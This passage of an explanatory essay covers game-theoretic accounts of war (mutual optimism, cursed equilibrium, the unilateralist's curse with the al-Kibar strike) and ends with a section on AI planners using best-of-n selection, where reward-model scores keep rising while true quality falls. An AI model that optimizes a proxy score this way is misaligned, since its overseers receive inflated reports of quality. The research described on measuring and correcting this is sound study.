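Fey and Ramsay prove the same result for two countries, which they call East and West. The countries start from the same prior and both know when a war is about to begin. War destroys value, and either country can choose a settlement instead. Take all the situations in which war would break out, and write *p* for a country's average chance of victory in them, *c* for its average cost and *s* for its average share under a settlement. Each country agrees to fight only if it expects at least as much from war as from settling:

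*p*(East) − *c*(East) ≥ *s*(East)

*p*(West) − *c*(West) ≥ *s*(West)

The two chances of victory add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the inequalities therefore gives

1 − *c*(East) − *c*(West) ≥ 1

which is impossible if war costs anything, so there are no such situations. The countries may have very different information about any one crisis. But because both know when a war is about to start, their averages cover exactly the same set of crises, and over that set they cannot both come out ahead.

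In the earlier example of mutual optimism, the two sides put their chances of winning at 45 and 80 percent. By this argument, they could not both keep those estimates once each knew the other wanted to fight. At least one would have to conclude that it had overrated itself or underrated its enemy.

Fey and Ramsay extend the result to leaders who reason imperfectly, either by ignoring some of the bad news they receive or by failing to notice that an expected warning never came. The result fails for a leader who has ruled out the truth, such as one who is bound to lose but considers only winning possible. It can also fail when the two sides have different priors. Van den Steen's commander and defender disagreed without any private information, so neither would learn anything from the other's willingness to fight.

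### Terms that the enemy finds worse than war

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected that the result comes entirely from one of these conditions, which lets either side impose the settlement on an enemy that would rather fight. In their example, two states each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would each lose 25 by fighting, so war is worth 25 to each. The settlement gives the first state 80 and the second 20. The second state would do better by fighting, but there is no war because the first chooses to settle and the second cannot refuse. Neither state has any private information, so inference cannot explain the peace.

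The condition makes sense for a bet, which anyone can decline. Fey and Ramsay's theorem belongs to a family of results in economics showing that two people cannot both expect to gain from trading a risky asset if each knows that the other wants to trade. Slantchev and Tarar point out that someone who declines a trade keeps what he has, whereas a state that wants to avoid a war may have to make concessions. A trader with good information also tries to hide it, but a strong state wants its enemy to know that it is strong, because it will then get better terms. A weak state wants its enemy to believe the same thing, so a threat to fight is weak evidence of strength unless making it carries a real risk of war.

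Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which one state makes a single offer and its enemy, which knows its own strength, either accepts or fights. For instance, if the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, a strong enemy that wins 75 percent of the time will accept no less than 65, and a weak one that wins 25 percent of the time will accept no less than 15.

If the two kinds of enemy are equally likely, the state does best to offer 15. A weak enemy accepts, which leaves the state with 85. A strong enemy fights, and the state can expect 25 − 10 = 15. The state averages 50, compared with 35 if it offers 65, which both kinds would accept. The offer of 65 is better only if the probability that the enemy is strong is above 71 percent.

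In this example, war breaks out half the time even though both sides are rational. The state correctly estimates that its gamble is worth 50. Before making the offer, it has an even chance of beating an enemy of unknown strength, so a war would be worth 40. But only strong enemies refuse, so the wars the state fights are worth 15. A government that kept using its estimate from before the refusal would overestimate the value of fighting by 25 points. Company A had a similar problem, except that the seller's acceptance, rather than a refusal, should have lowered its estimate.

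Fey and Ramsay had already criticized models of this kind in 2007. Once its offer is refused, the state knows that its enemy is strong, and it would rather raise the offer than fight. They argue that the state would call its enemy if it had a hot line, so war breaks out only because the model allows no second offer.

Slantchev and Tarar give two answers. The first adds a third kind of enemy, which wins half the time. If all three kinds are equally likely, the state still begins by offering 15. After a refusal it would offer 40, not 65, and so would risk war again. The second answer is that a state never has to concede anything if it can always delay the war by calling again. With a permanent hot line, their model is always peaceful, but the dissatisfied state is stuck with terms it finds worse than war. Real crises have deadlines, and a state in that position would probably attack.

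Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that Slantchev and Tarar had defined optimism by its result. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, the state that makes the offer counts as optimistic exactly when its beliefs lead it to make the risky offer, so the finding that war requires optimism is unsurprising. The other state knows the true chance of victory, so it cannot be optimistic. Fey and Ramsay also show that the connection between war and optimism no longer holds if the second state is even slightly unsure of the first state's strength, because even a weak second state then sometimes refuses the offer. Such refusals become very rare as the uncertainty shrinks, which weakens the objection.

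A more substantial objection comes from a version in which neither state knows the other's strength. Each is strong or weak with equal probability. States of equal strength have even chances of winning, a strong state beats a weak one, say, 80 percent of the time, and each side loses 5 by fighting. Knowing only its own strength, a strong state values war at 60 and a weak one at 30, so the two states' values add up to more than the prize of 100 only when both are strong. Yet in every equilibrium, a strong state that receives an offer rejects it, whether it comes from a strong state or a weak one. Some wars therefore break out between a strong state and a weak one, even though their values add up to only 90 and both could have gained from dividing the prize.

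Much of this dispute is about what mutual optimism means. One definition requires both sides to still expect to gain when fighting starts, with each knowing that the other is willing to fight. Rational leaders with the same prior cannot be mutually optimistic in this sense. A looser definition requires only that each side's private information led it to hold out for more than the other would give, and this kind of optimism can start a war. On either definition, a state should lower its estimate of its chances of winning when an enemy refuses a deal that a weak enemy would have accepted.

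How far the state should lower its estimated chance of victory depends on why the enemy is fighting. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that a country may fight because it has high resolve, even if it thinks it will probably lose. Resolve affects whether the enemy fights but not who wins. In the two-enemy example, if half of the weak enemies also refuse the offer because they care so much about the prize, two thirds of the enemies that refuse are strong, and the state's chance of victory after a refusal is 42 percent instead of 25. If every weak enemy had that much resolve, a refusal would reveal nothing about the enemy's strength, and the state's estimate from before the offer would still be correct.

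Debs applies this to July 1914. When Russia ordered a general mobilization, which was certain to start a European war, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. In his account, Russian officials were not confident of winning but were resolved to fight anyway. French and German leaders welcomed their enemies' decisions to fight because these seemed to justify their own plans to attack. He adds that leaders have reason to discount an enemy's public predictions of a quick victory, since a government fighting out of resolve rather than confidence will also make such predictions to keep up its troops' morale.

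Fey and Ramsay also doubt that optimism explains Germany's decision. They quote Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who wanted to fight before the expected conflict with Russia a year or two later. A leader with that motive could go to war with a fairly low estimate of his chances if he expected them to get worse.

### When either side can attack

A state that wants peace cannot always have it, because an enemy can attack. Fey and Ramsay's 2019 examples use the simplest game with this feature. The first state chooses whether to fight. If it doesn't, the second state chooses. If neither fights, each gets half of a prize worth 100.

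If the enemy is going to attack, there will be a war whatever the country decides, so the country should decide as if it already knew that the enemy would not attack. Fey and Ramsay compare this to the winner's curse. Voters face a similar problem, because a vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, and a tie is evidence about what the other voters know.

In the first example, a new weapon such as poison gas has just appeared. A country of type A can attack with gas. Type B has gas masks but cannot use gas itself, and type C has neither. The three types are equally likely, and each country knows only its own. The table gives a country's chance of victory in percent:

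| Country's type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 90 | 56.7 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 50 | 56.7 |
| C | 10 | 50 | 50 | 36.7 |

The averages are 17/30 for types A and B and 11/30 for type C. Fey and Ramsay call these averages naive because they don't account for what the enemy chooses to do. If war costs each side less than 1/15 of the prize, or 6.7 points, types A and B expect more from war than the 50 points they would get from peace. With a cost of 5 points, they value war at 51.7, and type C values it at 31.7.

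Type C never attacks, because its chance of victory is never better than even. Type A always attacks, because it would win 56.7 percent of the time if enemies of every type held back, and if enemies of type A or B attack, its chances against those that still hold back are higher.

Because every type A attacks, an enemy that holds back must be a B or a C. Against those two, type A wins (30 + 90)/2 = 60 percent of the time, so attacking is worth 55 and type A is right to attack. Type B wins only (50 + 50)/2 = 50 percent of the time, so attacking is worth 45 to it and it holds back. Fey and Ramsay prove that this is the game's only equilibrium.

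The naive average is too high for type B because type B's whole advantage is against type A. A type A enemy will attack anyway, so type B gets the benefit of its gas masks without starting a war. By attacking, it can only add wars against types B and C, where the masks are useless. Learning that the enemy is not type A raises type A's chances of winning but lowers type B's.

Of the nine equally likely pairings, the five that include an A end in war. Two Bs stay at peace, although each would prefer war based only on its own information, so mutual optimism does not guarantee war. War does not require mutual optimism either, because an A attacks a C that expects to do badly.

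The second conclusion holds for every game in which either side can start a war and the settlement does not depend on how the two sides behave. Fey and Ramsay show that if such a game has an equilibrium with war, some of the wars in it occur without mutual optimism. This follows from the same adding-up argument as the 2007 theorem. They also show that if even one type of one country expects more from war than from settlement, there is always some risk of war.

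In Fey and Ramsay's analogy, two students share an office, and either can switch on the light. The light will often be on when both are there, but also when only one is, so the presence of both cannot explain why it is on.

One limitation of the game is that neither state can offer better terms. If a C knew it was facing an A, it would be willing to give up far more than half of the prize, because war would leave it with only 5. But it doesn't know, and the rules wouldn't allow the offer even if it did.

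### Attacking because the enemy held back

Fey and Ramsay's second example has no optimists at all. Types A and B are equally strong, and type C has a weakness that the other two can exploit:

| Country's type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| C | 35 | 35 | 50 | 40 |

If war lowers each side's payoff by 10, types A and B value it at 45 and type C at 30. All three prefer the 50 they would get from peace, and there is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

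There is also an equilibrium in which types A and B attack and only type C holds back. Any enemy that holds back must then be a C, which a country of type A or B beats 65 percent of the time. Attacking such an enemy is worth 55, more than peace. A country of type A therefore faces these payoffs:

| Enemy | If it attacks | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 55 | 50 |
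| Average | 45 | 43.3 |

War now breaks out in eight of the nine pairings, more often than in the first example, which had many optimists. Everyone is worse off than in the peaceful equilibrium. Types A and B average 45 instead of 50, and type C averages 33.3.

No one is mistaken about the value of fighting. A country of type A knows that it would do better if everybody held back, but it can't make that happen alone, and its own restraint would only spare countries of type C. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what leaders expect. If they expect all types to hold back, they don't see restraint as a sign of weakness, so it gives them no reason to attack. If they expect strong enemies to attack, an enemy that holds back looks like an easy target. The second equilibrium exists whenever war costs between 5 and 15.

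### Leaders who miss the connection

The leaders in these examples draw the right conclusion from what the enemy does, but most of the bidders in the laboratory auctions did not. Real leaders may be no better than those bidders. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) examines players who know how strong their rivals tend to be and how often they can expect to win, but ignore the link between the two.

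In its simplest example, each of two states has resources of either *R* or 0, with equal probability, and knows only its own. In peace, each keeps what it has. In war, the winner takes everything, less a cost *c*, and the loser gets nothing. Equally rich states have even chances, and a rich state beats a poor one with probability *p*. A careful rich state considers the two possible enemies separately and values war at

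½ × ½ × (2*R* − *c*) + ½ × *p* × (*R* − *c*)

A naive one multiplies its average chance of winning by the average prize:

(¼ + ½*p*) × (3*R*/2 − *c*)

If *R* is 100, *p* is 0.98 and *c* is 10, the careful state expects 47.5 + 44.1 = 91.6 from war, and the naive state expects 0.74 × 140 = 103.6. Peace is worth 100, so only the naive state prefers war.

The naive state is right that it would win 74 percent of its wars and that the average prize is 140. But the large prize, 190, comes from beating a rich enemy, which it does only half the time. The enemy it almost always beats has nothing to take, so victory leaves the state with only its own 100, less the cost of the war.

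The naive state overvalues war by *R* × (*p* − ½)/4, which is 12 here, whether it is rich or poor. A careful poor state values war at −1.6 and a naive one at 10.4, while peace is worth 0. With these numbers, all of the naive states and none of the careful ones prefer war. Two naive rich states that meet expect a combined 207.2 from a war over 200, so they are mutually optimistic.

The example depends on a rich state being nearly certain to beat a poor one. If *p* were 0.8, a naive rich state would value war at 91 and stay at peace, though it would still be 7.5 points too optimistic. A naive poor state is more willing to fight, since it prefers war at any cost below 50.

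*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* proves that naive players overvalue war whenever stronger enemies are both harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat. This condition fits wars of conquest better than the dispute over the province. The province is worth 100 whichever enemy the planner defeats, so the planner would get the right answer by multiplying its average chance of victory by the prize, if the enemy's behavior had not yet revealed anything about the enemy's strength.

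Naive states can spend either more or less on fighting than careful ones. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* also has a version in which each state chooses how much to spend on winning. If war has no other cost, a naive poor state spends 10.9 and a careful one 7.7. But if the winner also has to pay a fixed cost of 120, a naive rich state spends less than 4 and a careful one 10.

### How cursed a leader has to be

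The naive player is an extreme case of a more general idea. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes players who correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number *χ* between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. At 0 the player is fully rational, and at 1 the player sees no connection between what others do and what they know.

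Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car on sale for $1,000. Half of such cars are worthless, and the other half are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which kind the car is and will sell only if it is worthless, so a fully rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer thinks that a car on offer has a *χ*/2 chance of being good and values it at $1,500 × *χ*. If *χ* is above two thirds, the cursed buyer pays $1,000 and always gets a worthless car.

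A cursed rich state values war at 91.6 + 12*χ*. It prefers war if *χ* is above 0.7, so it has to be about as cursed as the person who buys the car.

Being cursed makes no difference if other people's information doesn't affect a player's own payoff. A leader can therefore safely ignore what the enemy's actions reveal if he is unsure only about its private costs, but not if he is unsure about its strength. Eyster and Rabin also distinguish the mistake from overconfidence, since the buyer of the car has no private information to be overconfident about. Similarly, a leader could have a modest opinion of his own army and intelligence service and still be too optimistic about fighting, because he has not asked why the enemy refused his offer.

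Applying the idea to Fey and Ramsay's two examples gives opposite results. In the first, a cursed type B country thinks an enemy that holds back might still be a type A, and puts its own chance of victory at 50 + 6.7*χ* percent. With a cost of 5, it attacks if *χ* is above 0.75. If every country were that cursed, war would break out in eight of the nine pairings instead of five, and each of the three additional wars would, on average, leave both sides worse off.

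In the second example, a cursed country is less inclined to see restraint as weakness. A country of type A or B thinks it has a 65 − 10*χ* percent chance of beating an enemy that holds back. With a cost of 10, it attacks only if that chance is above 60 percent, so the warlike equilibrium disappears if *χ* is above one half. Failing to draw the inference prevents wars here but starts them in the first example, so better reasoning about the enemy would not always make war rarer.

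Eyster and Rabin compared their theory with data from several laboratory experiments. Any value of *χ* between 0 and 0.6 fitted the results better than full rationality did, except in one condition of one experiment. They also proved that when bidders are alike, being cursed can make the average winner lose money only if there are at least four bidders. This roughly matches Kagel and Levin's results, in which experienced bidders lost money only in the larger groups.

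But the theory does not explain all of the overbidding. In the takeover game, even a fully cursed Company A would offer only $37.50 a share. Most participants offered much more, so they must also have been making some other mistake.

It is uncertain whether the same is true of heads of government. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that leaders hold such beliefs, and relies on the behavior of bidders, traders and companies entering new markets. A real crisis also goes through many rounds of threats and offers, which give leaders more information that they can learn from or misread. In *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023) have since extended the theory to games with several stages.

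Experience might not correct the mistake. Eyster and Rabin suggest that people could stay fully cursed if they see what many earlier players did but not how much those players gained or lost, and never think through why those players acted as they did. Leaders usually learn how other countries' wars turned out, which should help. But a leader can count how often enemies backed down in past crises without learning whether those enemies were weak.

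## Several states able to strike the same target

In September 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. The United States had known about the reactor for months and could have destroyed it, but had decided not to. If the two governments wanted the same thing and disagreed only about whether a strike would do more good than harm, the more optimistic one made the decision for both.

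*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general case, in which several agents share a goal, each estimate the value of an act, and can each do it alone. The act goes ahead if the most optimistic agent favors it, so it happens too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased. In one of the paper's examples, 19 countries decide against spraying aerosols into the atmosphere to cool the planet, and a twentieth does it anyway. Applying the model to a military strike is an inference.

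### The most optimistic state decides

Suppose several states could each strike the same target. Compared with leaving the target alone, a strike has the same true value for all of them, no matter which one carries it out. Each state's estimate is that value plus an independent error, and a state strikes if its estimate is above zero.

The chance of a mistaken strike is then the same as for one planner with as many bad plans as there are states. If the strike's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 16 percent with one state and about 50 percent with four. But a planner with four plans can see that three of the estimates are lower than the highest, whereas each state sees only its own estimate.

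Underestimating the strike's value does almost no harm. If the strike is worth +1, it fails to happen only if all four states underestimate it enough to hold back, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of a large group will probably be right if each member is right more often than not. The four states together have enough information to avoid most mistakes. If they averaged their estimates, the strike worth −1 would look worthwhile only 2 percent of the time.

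As with the planner's attack plans, shared errors make a mistaken strike less likely. If the states rely on some of the same intelligence and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 percent chance falls to 37 percent. Time can make a mistaken strike more likely, because a state that holds back this year can reconsider next year, perhaps under a new government with a fresh estimate, but a strike cannot be undone.

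### How cautious each state should be

A state can allow for the curse by striking only if its estimate of the strike's value is above a threshold greater than zero. To calculate the best threshold, Bostrom and colleagues assume a prior in which the value of the act follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also assume that the errors in the agents' estimates have the same standard deviation, and that every agent knows all this and uses the same threshold. The best threshold is then 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

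Suppose one of four states estimates the value of a strike at exactly 1. Given the prior, it should attribute half of that to error and expect the strike to be worth 0.5. But its decision matters only if none of the other three strikes, which means their estimates are all below 1. Taking that into account lowers the expected value from 0.5 to 0, so the state has no reason to prefer striking to holding back.

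| Number of states | Threshold | Chance of a strike worth −1 | Chance of a strike worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 29% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 9% | 94% |

With four states, the higher threshold prevents about four fifths of the mistaken strikes but only 6 percent of the good ones. But the right threshold depends on the prior. If most possible strikes are bad ideas, as Fearon's bargaining argument suggests, the threshold should be even higher.

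### Israel, the United States and al-Kibar

The al-Kibar case fits the model in some ways. According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, found photographs of the reactor on a Syrian official's computer in March 2007, and Israel showed them to the Americans the next month. The two governments agreed on the basic facts and risks but reached opposite conclusions. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, feared that a strike would lead to war with Syria and Hezbollah. Israeli officials thought that Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, would probably not retaliate if Israel kept quiet and let him deny that the reactor had existed. Both countries would have suffered from a wider war, so this was largely a disagreement about a shared consequence.

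The Israelis were right that Syria would not retaliate. But one good outcome doesn't establish that the strike had a positive expected value, and even the outcome of a strike can be hard to judge. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* discusses Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The attack succeeded by Israel's own standard because it destroyed the reactor, but it was arguably a strategic failure for Israel's longer-term security.

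But the model fits poorly in other ways, because it assumes that every agent cares only about the common good. Israel saw a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence, while President George W. Bush had to consider how Americans would react to another preventive attack after Iraq. The two governments could have agreed on every consequence of the strike and still disagreed about whether to carry it out.

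Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note that a self-interested agent can harm the common good in two ways. It may overestimate its gain, or it may correctly expect to gain at others' expense. Suppose a strike is worth −1 to the group but, because of a private benefit, +0.5 to the attacker. With the same errors as before, the attacker will strike 69 percent of the time, and striking will be in its own interest. Correcting its estimate for selection would make it more cautious, but it would still ignore the harm to others.

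But each state also has a reason to leave the strike to another, because the attacker risks its own pilots and is the most likely target of retaliation, while the others share the benefit. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, first urged Bush to lead the attack. If the attacker bears an extra loss of 1 that the other states do not, a state that takes its estimate at face value will strike only if the estimate is above 1. This happens to be the best threshold for four states, so the wish to leave the strike to another state could cancel the curse. If the extra loss were larger, the states would strike too rarely.

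### What the remedies require

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this: sharing information, correcting one's own estimate, and deferring to the group.

The table compares several rules for four states by their average gain per opportunity relative to never striking. The prior and errors are the same as for the thresholds.

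| Rule for four states | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Any state strikes if its own estimate is above 0 | 0.23 |
| All four must favor the strike | 0.23 |
| One state, named in advance, decides for all | 0.28 |
| Any state strikes if its own estimate is above 1 | 0.33 |
| At least three of the four must favor the strike | 0.33 |
| The states pool their estimates and decide together | 0.36 |
| Everyone knows the true value | 0.40 |

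In the model, the states do best by sharing information, but al-Kibar shows two difficulties with this. Israel shared its evidence with the United States, and they still disagreed. Sharing more widely would also have been risky. Spector and Cohen point out in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* that going to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, might have forced Israel to compromise its intelligence. Syria would then have defended the site heavily, and could have stalled until the reactor was running and an attack might have spread radiation. Olmert even worried that American officials who opposed the strike would leak the plan.

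States that share evidence may also share its mistakes, so a second government's agreement adds very little unless it checks that evidence. Remembering the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons, Bush told his agencies to verify Israel's claims, and they compared Israel's photographs with American satellite images.

A state can correct its own estimate without communicating with the others by asking what the strike would be worth if every other state able to carry it out had decided against it. But it has to know how many such states there are, how good their information is and why they are holding back. If they want to avoid the burden of striking, or expect someone else to strike, their restraint is weak evidence of the strike's value. Restraint by these states is otherwise a reason to doubt the strike, whereas in the two-sided crisis game an enemy that holds back may be weak and therefore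 worth attacking. A government that confuses the two situations could take its allies' doubts as encouragement. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage the full calculation.

Under the third remedy, each agent may keep its own opinion but lets the group decide: "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias toward acting, although it ignores everyone else's information. A majority vote uses that information and prevents one extreme estimate from determining the outcome.

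Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If each of four states can veto a strike worth +1, at least one will wrongly veto it half the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. They accept that many vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good.

A vote on whether to strike works only if the states that lose it comply. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for attacking Osirak in 1981, but Israel struck al-Kibar in 2007. Spector and Cohen report that the Council did not debate the second attack. American microbiologists did suspend recombinant DNA research in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules, but they were not military rivals.

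The states must also decide who votes. If only those able to strike can vote, the result may lean toward striking, because a government that thought such attacks were a bad idea may never have bought the necessary aircraft. Neighboring countries would bear some of the consequences without a say. If one state insists on voting but intends to strike whatever the result, the others have little reason to include it.

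When the states can't hold a vote, a state can try to predict how the others would vote, and strike only if it expects a majority in favor. Even poor predictions help, provided the state realizes that it is unusually optimistic.

### Rational agents and the curse

The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* accepts the mathematics but stresses that the result depends on agents being irrational. It replaces the numerical estimates with a good or bad signal that is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose 15 agents are considering a project that is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each goes ahead if its own signal is good. An agent with a good signal should then reason that its choice matters only if the other 14 all had bad signals. Those 14 signals would easily outweigh its own, so it should hold back.

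But if everyone reasons this way, nobody ever acts. Holding back then reveals nothing about anyone's signal, so an agent with a good signal should go ahead. Rational agents who can't communicate would therefore act on a good signal only some of the time, about 15 percent in this example. If the project is harmful, at least one of the 15 will then go ahead 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all simply followed their signals. A majority vote would approve it only 2 percent of the time.

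Agents with numerical estimates don't need to choose randomly, because they can get the same effect by acting only when their estimates exceed a threshold. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong 2012) gives the underlying game-theoretic result, that if identical agents with a common goal all use the best shared strategy, none of them can do better by switching to another.

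Only evidence can show whether governments behave this way. Oil companies bid cautiously when they knew that a neighbor had better information, but most laboratory bidders adjusted their bids too little. A government that could strike a reactor gets far less practice than either group.

### Has acting alone usually been good?

Another blog post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone usually does far more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall. It seems to imply, for instance, that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most of the people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them.

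They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also argue that the curse may have done some good by offsetting pressures to conform. Removing the curse while leaving those pressures in place could then make things worse. A commenter on the post adds that Ellsberg's colleagues had their own reasons to keep the papers secret, so he and they were not pursuing a common good. Tubman and the slaveholders certainly did not share a goal either. These examples are therefore weak evidence about groups that share a goal, but they show that a majority of those able to act can misjudge what is right.

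Fear of retaliation, legal objections and the cost to the attacker all discourage military strikes for reasons unrelated to the curse. If these restraints are already strong, a state that also raises its threshold for striking to correct for the curse may hold back too often.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem in practice. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests will probably catch any danger. Countries also share information when they negotiate at length over problems such as pollution. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small risks of enormous harm. A strike that might start a wider war carries a risk of the last kind. Armstrong notes that such risks are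 hard to model because data is scarce, so estimates of them differ widely. The state that most underrates the danger is then likely to be badly wrong, and no later test can catch the mistake after it strikes.

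## AI agents that generate and rank many plans

An AI planner can overrate an attack for the same reason as a human staff choosing among ten plans, but it can have far more plans to choose from. In the DASH-2 exercise, software from each of two vendors produced about 300 solutions per problem in an hour. No commander can read 300 plans, so software has to narrow them down, commonly through best-of-*n* selection.

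A language model writes *n* candidate answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ. A scorer rates each candidate, and the program uses the highest-scoring one. The scorer can be a simulator, a set of test questions or a reward model, which is a second AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

The inflation comes in at the last step, because picking the top score favors large positive errors. *Decision System Engineering* gives the size of the effect when the candidates differ in quality. Write *σ* for the standard deviation of the errors, and *λ* for the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The top score is then too high by an average of

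*σ* × √(1 − *λ*) × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected disappointment for *n* equally good options, such as 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose that the plans' true values and the errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 6 points, so that *λ* is one half. Compared with the average plan, the top-scoring one does this well:

| Number of candidates | Lead in score | Lead in true value |
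|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 19.9 | 9.9 |
| 256 | 24.0 | 12.0 |

Generating more candidates is worthwhile here because the chosen plan keeps getting better. But half of its estimated lead is always error, so the overestimate grows as fast as the improvement. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each action is worth, has a version of this problem called maximization bias. An algorithm that values a situation by the highest of its noisy estimates of what the actions are worth tends to overrate it.

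### When more candidates make the answer worse

With real reward models, the true quality of the chosen answer often rises at first and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Gao and colleagues described this pattern in 2023, and more recent work helps explain it.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers questions that have a right answer. Best-of-*n* succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, this depends mostly on average scores, so a scorer that usually rates right answers higher will help. With many candidates, it depends on the most extreme scores. If the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers, a wrong answer will eventually score highest as the number of candidates grows.

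For example, suppose that half of the candidates are right. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of choosing a right answer is then:

| Number of candidates | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

The average top score rises all the way down the table, so someone who looked only at scores would see steady improvement. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as *e* raised to the power

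(difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)

which is about 7 candidates in this example. They propose estimating it without knowing which answers are right, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assuming that the curve with the higher average belongs to the right answers. The method would fail on questions where the scorer usually prefers wrong answers.

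Plans of attack may have the same problem. If the worst plans are also the hardest to score, perhaps because they rely on surprise or an untested weapon, then the longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to choose one of them.

The effect of increasing *n* also depends on whether the scorer overrates rare or common answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small set of possible outputs. When the scorer overrated rare, bad outputs, average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 as *n* grew, then fell toward 0.10 as *n* approached 4,096. When the scorer's largest error was on an output that was already common, true reward fell from the start. Keeping *n* small therefore protects against errors on rare outputs but not on common ones.

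Measurements on real models agree with these calculations. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that best-of-*n* lowers accuracy at large *n* even as the reward model's scores continue to rise. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a better scorer postpones the problem. They treated the ratings of a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and trained much smaller scorers on up to 300,000 of its comparisons between answers. They applied best-of-*n* to 128 prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest true gain each scorer achieved at any *n*.

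The highest gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40 percent. The theory also implies that the number of candidates should grow no faster than the number of comparisons used to build the scorer. A developer who generates a hundred times as many plans without improving the scorer may end up with a worse plan. The experiment probably understates this danger, because it cannot detect the large model's own mistakes.

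### Testing the winner again

A developer can measure the inflation by testing the winner on questions that played no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang (2026) did this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Every round used the same questions. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the model never used for selection.

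With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the 600 questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. Two existing tools for improving prompts also overstated their gains with 16 selection questions, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

These loops closely resemble a planner who compares attack plans with a known settlement, because keeping the current instructions is always an option and most of the alternatives are worse. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were real improvements. Hu and Tang calculate that when a loop adopts a rewrite that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. The planner with a single plan worth −1 made the same error, since its estimates averaged +0.53 when it attacked,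 which was 1.53 too high.

Their model predicted the average overstatement well for versions adopted in the first round. With 16 questions, it predicted 9.0 points, and the actual figure was 9.1. Its predictions were sometimes wrong by several points for a particular model and task. Their figures also imply that about 40 to 56 percent of the variance of the errors was common to all the rewrites in a round, partly because the loop compared every rewrite with the same current version. Plans of attack also share errors when a planner compares them all with the same uncertain settlement.

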